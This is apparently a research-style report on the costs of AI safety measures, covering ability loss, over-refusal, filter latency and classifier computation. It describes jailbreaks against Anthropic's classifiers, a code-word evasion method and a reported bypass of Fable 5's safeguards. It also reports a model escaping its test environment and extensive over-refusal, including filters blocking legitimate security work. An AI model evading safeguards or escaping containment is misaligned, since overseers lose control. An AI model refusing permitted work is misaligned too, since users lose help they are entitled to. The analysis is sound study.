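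After identical post-training, the average score on seven ability tests was 0.49 for the ordinary model and 0.45 for the model that had seen the synthetic text throughout pretraining. Adding the text only near the end of pretraining gave 0.47. The researchers call this a "minimal tax", which is reasonable for the average, but the score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two options per question, fell from 0.66 to 0.55. Guessing would score about 0.50, so the model lost about two thirds of its advantage over chance. Late insertion avoided much of that loss but lowered the MMLU score by 6 points. Each run took about 20,000 H100-hours, too many for the researchers to repeat runs, so some of these differences may be random variation.

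The same researchers also tested filtering, which removes text instead of adding it. They trained a model without most discussion of AI by replacing the 9.3% of pretraining documents that a blocklist had flagged. Its average ability score was 0.48, one point below the ordinary model's, but misaligned choices fell only from 45% to 31%. Filtering therefore reduced ability less than adding text did, but was much less effective at reducing misaligned choices.

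Filters can also target dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) applies this to open-weight models, whose users can undo a learned refusal by retraining them. *Alignment Pretraining* notes that such filtering can leave a model ignorant of a chosen technical topic. That ignorance is intended, so the tax is the useful knowledge lost with it. The tax should be small for a narrow topic with few legitimate uses, but it could be large for chemistry, where Young expects useful and dangerous knowledge to overlap permanently.

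### Can safety work make a model more useful?

InstructGPT showed that alignment training, in the broad sense, can make a model much more capable than the raw pretrained version, an effect called a negative alignment tax. *The case for a negative alignment tax* predicts more techniques with this effect.

A commenter on the post gives the example of an agent scripted to think through the consequences of an action before taking it. Checking whether the action will work makes the agent more capable. Also checking whether it is ethical takes slightly longer, so that part still has a small tax. The two checks together can be a net gain, but a developer could keep the first and drop the second.

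Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2026) found in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* that alignment made their models overconfident, so they averaged each model's weights from before and after alignment. Some of the averaged models were more accurate than either original and recovered much of the lost match between confidence and accuracy. Averaging can also reduce safety. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's IFEval score from 51.9 to 60.4 but cut its score for resisting harmful requests from 95.5 to 73.4.

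Safety training therefore improves ability in some cases, but the strongest examples also involve training in helpfulness, mathematics or code that a developer would want anyway.

### Unequal costs across languages

Most of these tests are in English. *Who Pays More for Safety?*, from August 2026, compared four released models with copies that the researchers had edited to remove refusals. Each pair answered harmless questions that sound sensitive, in English and five other languages. Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged which answer was more helpful. The paper measures the loss of helpfulness in each language as the percentage of comparisons in which the judge preferred the edited copy.

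Safety training generally removed more ability in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai than in English for Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B. The differences were smaller for Llama-3.3-70B. Outright refusals explained most of the loss on the hardest set of questions but little of it on the other two. On those two sets, the safety-trained models answered, but their answers had fewer practical steps and narrower coverage, which a multiple-choice test would not detect.

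Qwen3-32B showed the reverse pattern, with a usefulness loss of 57.4% in English and 44.1% in Arabic. The researchers' explanation is that its safety training hardly takes effect outside English, so speakers of other languages get less protection and therefore lose less usefulness.

Editing out refusals might itself have distorted the results, so the researchers also trained two copies of a smaller Qwen3 model. They trained both on the same 60,000 multilingual examples, then one on 20,000 ordinary examples and the other on 20,000 English safety examples. The measured loss was 57.9% in English and between 39.5% and 43.8% in four other languages. The loss was also larger in English for Qwen3-32B. This supports the editing method, but only for the one model family in which English speakers lose most. The main finding, that users of other languages usually lose more, still needs a similar check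 with multilingual safety data.

### Loss of variety

If retraining makes a model's answers all alike, the model can become more accurate on a single attempt but solve fewer problems over several attempts. Suppose an original model has a 30% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt, while a retrained one always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the original solves about 30 and the retrained model solves 60. With ten attempts, the original solves about 97 and the retrained model still solves 60.

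Several studies reviewed in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that, in reasoning tasks, fine-tuning raised success on the first attempt but lowered the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed. Making the model choose its words more randomly did not restore the lost variety in its answers.

The loss can also grow with model size. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that larger pretrained models give more varied answers than smaller ones, but post-training can make the larger ones less varied. In the same paper, training with annotations that preserve the variety learned in pretraining largely prevented the collapse on four tests. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) instead rewards a model for giving good answers that differ from one another, and adds to the prompt a marker that selects among them.

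Most of this research covers post-training as a whole, so it doesn't show how much variety safety training removes by itself. Some of the lost variety had little value. One study in the review counted only high-quality answers and found more variety among preference-trained models. For a developer who uses a model to brainstorm or to make many attempts at a proof, the remaining loss could matter more than a point or two on MMLU.

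### What predicts a large loss

The same safety data can affect two models of similar size very differently. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, training on STAR-1 lowered s1.1-7B's MATH-500 score from 81.4 to 54.3. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, it lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score only from 92.8 to 90.4. The training settings may have differed, but the models had also learned to reason from different amounts of data, about 1,000 examples for the s1.1 models and about 800,000 for the DeepSeek model. A skill learned from about 1,000 examples may be easy to displace by training on another 1,000.

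Deeper training doesn't protect a model's abilities from every safety dataset. Training on Huang and colleagues' DirectRefusal examples lowered a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's GPQA score by 15 points, exactly the gain from its reasoning training.

The loss also depends on the type of ability. Safety training generally reduced long reasoning and precise instruction-following more than multiple-choice knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, lost 12 points on IFEval and 1 on MMLU. The loss is likely to be large when a model is trained intensively on uniform, unfamiliar refusals after it has learned everything else, and small when it learns from its own answers and continues to train on its other skills. Training only a small add-on is a less reliable remedy. It worked for Xie and colleagues, but in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* a similar method cut Qwen2.5-7B's IFEval score to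 29.4, compared with 51.9 after full training.

### From small open models to leading ones

The 31-point loss in *Safety Tax* is probably a poor guide to the loss in leading products. Huang and colleagues deliberately used a simplified process that added safety training at the end. DeepSeek reports that R1's final training stage aimed to improve helpfulness and harmlessness while also refining reasoning. Any developer who saw a 31-point loss would change the method before release.

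There is little evidence from very large models. Sun and colleagues' 671-billion-parameter model lost 1.3 points on MMLU, but MMLU is among the tests least likely to reveal a loss. Xie and colleagues tested no model larger than 32 billion parameters, and the models in *Alignment Pretraining* were too weak for long tasks with tools, which are now a major use of leading models.

Tests on small models can also underestimate how much ability safety training removes. Small models have less advanced ability to lose, as the GPQA results show, and the loss of variety can be worse in larger models.

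## How often do safeguards block legitimate work?

Safeguards seem to block few everyday requests, but in 2026 they blocked enough cybersecurity work that some professionals switched to other models. Over-refusal, which means declining or blocking a legitimate request, leaves the user without help even if safety training has not reduced what the model can do.

### A model that refuses and a filter that blocks

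A trained model over-refuses when it has learned to react to a request's wording instead of its meaning. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked Meta's model Llama 2 where to buy a can of coke. It replied that the request was harmful and illegal and that it couldn't help anyone obtain drugs. The researchers attribute such mistakes to lexical overfitting, meaning that the model is too sensitive to certain words and phrases.

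The same habit can let dangerous requests through. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o3 twice for the same details of a circuit that ignites fireworks. o3 fully answered the request that read like an engineering problem and refused the one that began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance". Refusal training had taught o3 to judge the user's apparent intent, and it paid too little attention to what the answer would contain.

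Many developers also put a filter around the model. The filter is a smaller AI system, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, that blocks requests and answers that look harmful, even if the model would have answered. Developers can choose how cautious to make it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the filters to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and says it was much larger than in any of the company's earlier launches.

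A model can pass a test of over-refusal while the product around it blocks a lot of legitimate work. In Fable 5's system card, Anthropic reports that the model itself very rarely over-refuses on topics such as user wellbeing and bias, but the product's filters would still have blocked legitimate work by a security engineer.

Ability benchmarks rarely detect over-refusal, because few of their questions look suspicious. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) note in *OR-Bench* that even a random sample of natural prompts produces very few refusals. If a model refuses all 5 dangerous-looking questions in a 1,000-question test, its score falls by at most half a percentage point.

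Fable 5 was an exception because its filters covered so much science. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on the science test GPQA Diamond fell from 93% to 56%. If the test counted every blocked question as wrong, the filters blocked about 40% of the questions. In a small test at launch, the pseudonymous tester seconds0 found that the filters blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic questions, or 36%.

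When Fable 5's filters block a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 handled itself, 17.6% on those that went to the older model, and 22.0% overall. These figures imply that about 15% of tasks went to the older model. Because the overall rate was less than a point below Fable 5's own, a reader who saw only the overall rate would probably have missed how often the filters blocked requests.

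### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

To measure over-refusal, researchers write harmless prompts that a crude safeguard is likely to reject. XSTest has 250 of them, 25 for each of ten types. One type uses words with a second, violent meaning, as in "kill a Python process" (stop a computer program). Others are about violence in video games, historical atrocities or the private details of fictional characters. Röttger and colleagues also included 200 harmful prompts, made by changing the harmless ones as little as possible, for example to "kill a person", because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

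In 2023, Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of XSTest's harmless prompts and partly refused another 22%. GPT-4 fully refused 6%, mostly questions about fictional characters' private details. The test soon became too easy. Cui and colleagues note that Llama 3, released in 2024, could answer nearly all the harmless prompts properly.

They built OR-Bench to be larger and harder, using language models to write the prompts:

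1. A model with few safety restrictions writes 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, such as violence and privacy.
2. The same model rewrites each prompt as five harmless ones that might still trigger a refusal.
3. Three other models vote on whether each rewritten prompt is safe, and the test keeps those that a majority accepts.

This produced 80,000 prompts. At least three leading models had refused about 1,000 of them, which form a hard subset. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to about 2% of the prompts that pass the vote could still be harmful. The share is probably higher in the hard subset, since models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts. A sensible model would therefore refuse a few.

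The table shows how refusal rates on the hard subset changed between older and newer models.

| Older model | Refused | Newer model | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96% | Llama 3.1 70B | 3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | 57% | GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 91% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 10% | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88% |

These rates are out of date, and they don't measure how often models refuse requests in ordinary use. Cui and colleagues selected the hard prompts because models had refused them, and they acknowledge that this exaggerates the rates.

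Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. The January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused few harmless prompts, but it also refused only 62% of the harmful ones. When Cui and colleagues instructed it to be both helpful and safe, it refused about 35% more harmful prompts and 55% more harmless ones.

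Some newer models have a much better balance. RefusalBench, a 2026 comparison by Applied Scientific, sorts prompts into benign, borderline and dual-use (useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes). It scores refusals of dual-use prompts as correct.

| Model | Refused benign | Refused borderline | Refused dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% | 91% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 54% | 82% |
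| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 3% | 17% |
| GLM-5 | 0% | 0% | 9% |

Claude Opus 4.6 refused every dual-use prompt, but it also refused a third of the benign ones. Grok 4.20 refused most of the dual-use prompts and almost none of the benign ones, so refusing dual-use prompts doesn't have to mean refusing as many benign ones as it did for most of the 2024 models.

### Rates in ordinary use

Developers' own tests on benign requests give far lower rates. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.1 reports an over-refusal rate of 0.08%, with a margin of error of 0.09 percentage points. The 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 places it among the recent models that over-refuse least. On security-related coding cases, however, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

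The share of real sessions that a product's filters interrupt is the closest measure of their effect on ordinary use. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Anthropic's early figure for Fable 5 was fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This includes correct blocks as well as mistakes, and a session can contain many requests. If a typical session had 20 requests and blocks occurred at random, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests.

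### Why most flagged requests are harmless

Even an accurate filter mostly flags harmless requests if harmful ones are rare. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of these but also flags 0.4% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful and the filter catches 95. It also flags about 4,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only about 2% of the flagged requests are harmful:

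$$\frac{95}{95 + 4{,}000} \approx 0.023$$

The filter blocks 42 legitimate requests for every harmful one it stops. Catching all 100 harmful requests would barely change this ratio, but cutting false flags to 0.05% of legitimate requests would raise the harmful share of blocked requests to 16%.

Interrupting forty-two users may be worthwhile if it prevents one serious attack, but not if the attacker can get the same help from another model or rephrase the request and try again.

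### Fifty calls in a row

False flags add up over a long task in the same way as small losses of ability. If a filter wrongly flags a share $f$ of an agent's calls to a model, independently of one another, the chance that it interrupts a harmless task of $n$ calls is

$$1 - (1-f)^n.$$

| Calls in the task | Interrupted at 0.4% per call | Interrupted at 0.05% per call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.05% |
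| 10 | 4% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 18% | 2.5% |
| 200 | 55% | 10% |

A filter that interrupts one in 250 questions would stop nearly one in five tasks that require 50 calls. A fallback model reduces the disruption by letting the task continue with less capable help.

False flags cluster by subject because filters look for particular subjects, and an agent auditing a company's software mentions vulnerabilities in call after call. Suppose 2% of tasks are security work, and a filter flags 20% of the harmless calls in those tasks and none elsewhere. The average is still 0.4% per call, but only about one in 70,000 security tasks of 50 calls would finish without an interruption. Overall, the filter would stop about 2% of tasks, instead of the 18% it would stop if the flags were spread evenly across all calls. A security firm would find the product almost unusable, even though most customers would notice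 nothing.

### The dispute over security work

Complaints about Fable 5 began within days of its release. cnBeta's *网络安全研究人员质疑Anthropic Fable安全护栏过于严格* (2026) reports that Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, found that Fable 5 rejected anything even slightly related to security, including a request to read a blog post. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, said that even asking for secure code set off the filters, which seemed to react to keywords. He still thought it was better to start with strict rules and loosen them later.

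Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and on June 12 the US government put export controls on the model. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It also said that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the new filter probably added little direct protection from attackers.

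In *The safety penalty*, published in August, Bianco (2026) argued that safeguards that block legitimate security work put defenders at a disadvantage, because attackers can choose models that don't refuse. Bianco writes for Cisco Talos, the security research group of Cisco, which sells security services. The article's main example is a July incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and the switch delayed its response.

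./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) describes a similar experience from an individual engineer. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, found a security flaw in the engineer's own product that needed only a one-line fix, but the safeguards then stopped the work. The engineer finished the job with GLM 5.3, another open-weight model.

Both cases are anecdotes, so they show that a block can delay work or lead a customer to go elsewhere, but not how often that happens. Bianco advises companies to record their models' refusal rates, which would provide that figure.

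Anthropic says it blocks a wide margin around harmful requests because filters sometimes miss them and users can trick the filters. With that margin, a small trick is likely to unlock only something low-risk. The company said it knew the false flags would frustrate users but accepted them so it could make the model's other abilities widely available.

The two sides disagree less about principle than their tone suggests. Anthropic classes incident response, malware analysis and fixing known vulnerabilities as benign in its list of what the filters are meant to stop, so blocking such work is a mistake by its own standard. Anthropic deliberately blocks penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its systems, because the same request could come from a criminal. It also aims to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find.

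This partly answers the objection that attackers will use another model, because no other model would give them that extra ability. The objection is much stronger for low-risk work that other models can already do. Anthropic says it would like to allow most of this work but still blocks "a large fraction" of it.

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. If those were the only two categories, these figures imply that about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were in cybersecurity. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust. If so, more than half of Fable 5.1's blocks added little or no safety.

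Fable 5 also launched with hidden safeguards against work on developing leading language models. Anthropic later made them visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". A user who doesn't know about a restriction may mistake a limited answer for the best the model can do, and a count of refusals would miss that answer.

### Access for verified users

A filter can't tell a hired tester from a criminal if both send the same request. Developers have therefore begun to check who is asking. OpenAI runs a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026:

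| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | Up to 25 | None |

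Verification reduces blocked requests but adds paperwork and security controls. Applicants need a paid account, and individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations must use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least every seven days. Red Team Access also requires background checks and evidence of past testing work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the highest tier. Firms need separate approval to use the program for clients.

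The engineer objected to the wait, the ID check and the loss of any exemption from data retention. The last objection is only partly right. Anthropic normally keeps participants' data to look for misuse, but organizations already exempt for its Fable or Mythos models can stay exempt for internal work.

Helton, a security researcher, describes an easier experience in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, with approval coming a few days after applying. That is also an anecdote, and even a two-day review is too slow for a company that applies only after an attack has begun. Anthropic also warns that its safeguards may still block permitted work after approval.

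### Giving part of an answer

Verification helps professionals who can prove who they are. For everyone else, a developer can train the model to give as much help as is safe. OpenAI calls this safe completion and used it for GPT-5. During training, one score between 0 and 1 measures how safe an answer is, $s$, and another measures how helpful it is, $h$. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \times s$$

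Suppose a full answer to a risky question is perfectly helpful but clearly unsafe, so it scores $1 \times 0 = 0$. A bare refusal is safe but nearly useless and might score $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$. General guidance without the dangerous details might score $0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$, the highest of the three, so the model learns to give that.

Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matching models, one with refusals and one with safe completions, and compared them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest. Its safe answers were also more helpful than the refusal model's, by more than a point on a 1-to-4 scale for malicious prompts but only slightly for benign and dual-use ones.

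People who compared the two models' answers to questions about illicit behaviour also preferred the new method. They rated 90% of its answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model, and found its answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Its mistakes were also milder, with reviewers rating a third fewer answers clearly unsafe.

This is good evidence against a fixed trade-off between safety and helpfulness, because the two models differed only in their safety training. It is weaker evidence that safe completion fixes over-refusal. The large gain came on malicious prompts, where a bare refusal scores 1 point, a refusal with safety advice scores 2, and a refusal with useful alternatives scores 3. A model can therefore score much higher by refusing more constructively. Under XSTest, an answer that offers only alternatives would count as a full refusal.

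When asked the fireworks question, GPT-5 withheld the currents and resistances that o3 had supplied, and offered safety standards, a list of questions for suppliers and a circuit template without numbers. This is useful to a curious member of the public, but a licensed technician who needs the numbers still has to look elsewhere. The same limit remains in a later paper. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activity so that its refusals include explanations and constructive alternatives, but doesn't change which requests the model refuses.

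## How much time and computation do safeguards add?

The filters that Anthropic described in early 2025 added an estimated 24% to the computation behind an average answer, and the version it described a year later adds roughly 1%. How long users wait depends mostly on where a check sits in the system, so even a check that needs very little computation can delay a whole answer, and users may not notice a much larger one if it runs on other chips.

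Safeguards can add to three separate quantities: total computation, the time until the first word appears, and the time until the answer is complete. The two times differ greatly because chatbots usually display words as the model writes them, so people start reading long before the answer is complete.

Suppose the first word normally appears after 0.3 seconds and the rest of the answer takes 10 more. The answer has 20 sentences, each check takes 0.3 seconds, and a model that reasons about safety before answering spends 2 seconds doing so. These numbers are only an illustration.

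| Where the check sits | First word | Complete answer |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.3 s | 10.3 s |
| On the request, before the model starts | 0.6 s | 10.6 s |
| On the request, while the model starts | 0.3 s | 10.3 s |
| On each sentence, with the model pausing | 1.1 s | 16.3 s |
| On each sentence, while the model writes the next | 1.1 s | 10.6 s |
| On the complete answer, before the user sees it | 10.6 s | 10.6 s |
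| In the model's own reasoning | 2.3 s | 12.3 s |

Checking the request before the model starts answering adds 3% to the total time but doubles the wait for the first word. Checking the complete answer before showing it also adds 3%, but the user sees nothing for more than 10 seconds. For an agent working unattended, the two methods are equally good because nobody is reading the output as it is generated.

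### Checking while the model writes

In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate guard model that takes 36 milliseconds to check a sentence. They simulated its delays using recorded answers that averaged 160 tokens in 16 short sentences. A single check at the end added 36 milliseconds, while pausing to check after every sentence added 576. When the guard checked each sentence while the main model wrote the next, the delay was only 36 milliseconds, because only the last check ran after the model had finished writing. The delay stayed at 36 milliseconds for writing speeds up to 160 tokens a second. At 320, the model wrote sentences faster than the guard could check them, and the delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds.

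Overlapping saves time without reducing protection, because the guard makes the same checks as it does with pausing. These delays are for the complete answer. The user must also wait for the whole first sentence before seeing any of it, which delays the first word by about a quarter of a second at 40 tokens a second. The guard also wrongly flagged an average of 7.41% of safe answers across five test sets. Those sets contain many borderline cases, so the rate on ordinary traffic should be lower.

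Stopping a harmful answer early saved between 64 and 451 tokens per answer in the same tests. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, though, even the largest saving averages less than 0.05 tokens per request.

A guard can also check each token as fast as a model writes it. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) reports that a guard with 1 billion parameters needs 3.7 milliseconds per decision. That is 37.5% of the time an 8-billion-parameter model takes to write a token, and 3.7% of the time a 70-billion-parameter model takes. Running beside the smaller model on a second chip, the guard would add no visible delay but would keep that chip busy for more than a third of the time, so measuring delay alone would miss the added computation.

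Guards that explain their decisions can be slower, but the user doesn't have to wait for the explanation. *Protect* (2025) describes a guard that returns its decision first, after a median of 65 milliseconds for text and 107 for images, and then generates the explanation.

*ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on that checks every token before release, using numbers the main model computes internally instead of a second language model. On a single A800 chip, it lengthened the time to generate a 1,024-token answer from 19.32 to 21.71 seconds, or 12%. The added time was about 2.3 milliseconds per token and hardly changed for prompts of between 128 and 2,048 tokens. The add-on was better at detecting harmful answers as they were being generated than four separate guard models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, on four of five test sets.

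The add-on has about 16 million parameters, 0.2% as many as the model it guards, but it increased the time by 12%. A safeguard's size is evidently a poor guide to the delay it adds. Wei and colleagues ran one request at a time, so the increase could be quite different on a busy server.

### Anthropic's first classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two filters, one that checks the request and one that checks the answer. Both filters were versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model. To train them, the researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content, and had language models generate examples of both. The output filter scores the answer for forbidden content after every token and cuts it off if the score gets too high.

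The filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help, from 86% to 4.4% on a large set of machine-generated attacks. On 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web summary of the work, reports that this increase was not statistically significant, but with a sample of that size it could still be real.

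Sharma and colleagues reported an inference overhead, the extra cost of running the system, of 23.7%. They estimated it by applying Anthropic's list prices for each model to the average length of 1,000 real exchanges, which was 19,323 tokens in and 607 out. The input filter processes the whole prompt and the output filter only the answer, so about 97% of the filters' work is on the prompt. The overhead would be lower for a short question with a long answer, because writing a token with the main model costs far more than reading one with a filter. The estimate involved no timing and doesn't cover delay.

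The 0.38-point increase also comes from a different system than the one in the paper's best-known test. Participants in that test spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to all the forbidden questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of real traffic, which is too much for a commercial product. The later version, with the 0.38-point increase, covered only chemical weapons. When the improved method was applied to the prototype's broader list, which also included biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

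Anthropic later let the public attack a version that guarded against chemical-weapons questions. In about 3,700 hours, 339 participants found one universal jailbreak.

### A cheap first stage

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that using a second model as capable as the first to monitor every exchange could double the computation. A probe needs much less because it uses numbers the main model has already computed in order to answer. It is a small formula that turns those numbers into a score for harmfulness.

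In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared probes with separate filters of several sizes. Their best low-computation probe detected harmful requests about as well as a filter that needs 2% of the main model's computation. They put the probe's computation at about 0.1%, an illustrative figure because the true one is confidential. A retrained copy of the model's last layer, which needs roughly 4%, did slightly better than a filter that needs 25%. Nobody had yet attacked these detectors directly, so equal scores on previously collected attacks may not mean equal protection.

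*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to Anthropic's first system, which was built in three steps. Attackers had learned to hide harmful answers behind code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, which look innocent to a filter that checks only the output. The first step was therefore a single "exchange" filter that checks the answer together with the question. It was harder to fool but used 50% more computation than the old pair of filters.

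The second step was a cascade. A cheap filter screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to an expensive one, which makes the decision. A false alarm at the first stage costs a little computation instead of a refusal, so the designers can make that stage very suspicious. If the first stage costs $c_1$, the second $c_2$, and a share $f$ of traffic goes on to the second, the average cost is

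$$C = c_1 + f c_2.$$

In the first cascade, $c_1$ was about a third of $c_2$ and $f$ was about 10%, so the average computation was $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ of that needed to run the expensive filter on everything. The third step replaced the cheap filter with a probe, which reduced $c_1$ to almost zero and $f$ to 5.5%. This lowered the average computation to about 0.055, an eighth of the previous figure, which matches the saving the researchers report.

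| System | Computation (first system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange filter | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

A vulnerability counts as serious if one attack gets answers to more than five of the target questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

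The cascade's design explains only part of the saving. Computation drops 5.4-fold from the exchange filter to the cascade. The update to the more compute-intensive filter accounts for a factor of 3, and the lightweight first stage accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8. The advertised 40-fold saving is relative to the exchange filter, which uses the most computation of the four. Compared with the original pair, the saving is about 29-fold.

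The table compares the computation each safeguard uses with that of an earlier safeguard, so the 3.5 doesn't mean that an answer takes 3.5% more computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. The earlier figure of 23.7% was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which takes much less computation to run, so the same filter adds a larger percentage to it. Some of the fall from 23.7% to 1% therefore comes from changing the model.

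The improvement in refusals is also smaller than it looks. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. In the table, where the researchers built both systems themselves and set their thresholds in a similar way, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The cascade without the probe refused less often than either system.

Google found similar savings when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues report that their best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro while using less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. Sending only the uncertain cases to Flash produced fewer errors than using Flash for everything, with about a fiftieth of the computation. However, probes trained only on short prompts did badly on long ones, and training on long prompts took more than ten times as much computation.

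### Extra answers and extra thought

Best-of-$n$ sampling can also make answers safer, and its price is easy to work out if we follow Leike in expressing the tax as extra computation. If a system draws $n$ answers for a share $f$ of tasks and one for the rest, the tax is

$$f(n-1).$$

Always drawing two answers instead of one adds 100% to the computation. Drawing four for a tenth of tasks adds $0.1 \times 3$, or 30%. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* gives 40%, but a reader pointed out that the total is only 130% of the original computation, because the other tasks still need one answer each. Drawing 60,000 samples, as in one example of the equivalence theorem, would add about six million per cent.

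The formula counts the computation for reading the prompt again with every answer, although the model needs to read it only once. With the average lengths in Anthropic's sample, and assuming that writing a token takes five times as much computation as reading one, a second answer would add only about 14%. The delay is harder to avoid. Writing four answers in parallel takes about as long as writing one, but the system can't show any of them until it has compared all four, so in the timing example the first word would appear after more than 10 seconds.

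A reasoning model can instead think about safety before it answers. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains agents to write a separate block of safety thoughts when a task seems to need one. On harmless tasks, the share of Qwen2.5's tokens used for safety thoughts rose from 11% to 16%, and on harmful tasks it stayed below 20%. At 16%, the model writes about 19% more than it would without them. The user has to wait for these thoughts, because the model finishes thinking before it starts its answer. At 50 tokens a second, 100 tokens of safety thoughts delay the first word of the answer by 2 seconds.

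The same training cut another model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, from over 1,000 tokens per turn to 262. The reduction came from removing long-winded reasoning, and that model didn't rely on explicit safety thoughts, so the result doesn't show that safeguards save computation. A developer could probably train a model to be brief without making it any safer, so it would be fairer to compare the safety-trained model with an equally brief one.

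*ReasAlign* (2026) uses reasoning to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an agent will read. On most tests, it used more tokens than Meta SecAlign, a defence without the reasoning step. The difference was large on a cybersecurity test, where protection also improved substantially, and minimal on two others. On a test of ordinary instructions, it used fewer tokens. The counts include only tasks that the models completed, so a model doesn't appear more efficient because it gave up quickly. Generating several lines of reasoning and choosing among them multiplies the computation by roughly the number generated.

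### Cheaper at the same level of protection?

Reducing a safeguard's overhead is an improvement only if the safeguard still stops as much. Anthropic's comparison is the best evidence here because people tried to break each system, but they found only one serious vulnerability in the final system, and a single event is weak evidence. If the final system had been exactly as vulnerable as the original filters, we would expect about 3.7 such vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none (treating attempts as independent). If it had been as vulnerable as the cascade without a probe, that chance would be nearly 50%. The data are consistent with the final system being safer while using less computation, but they can't establish that it is safer.

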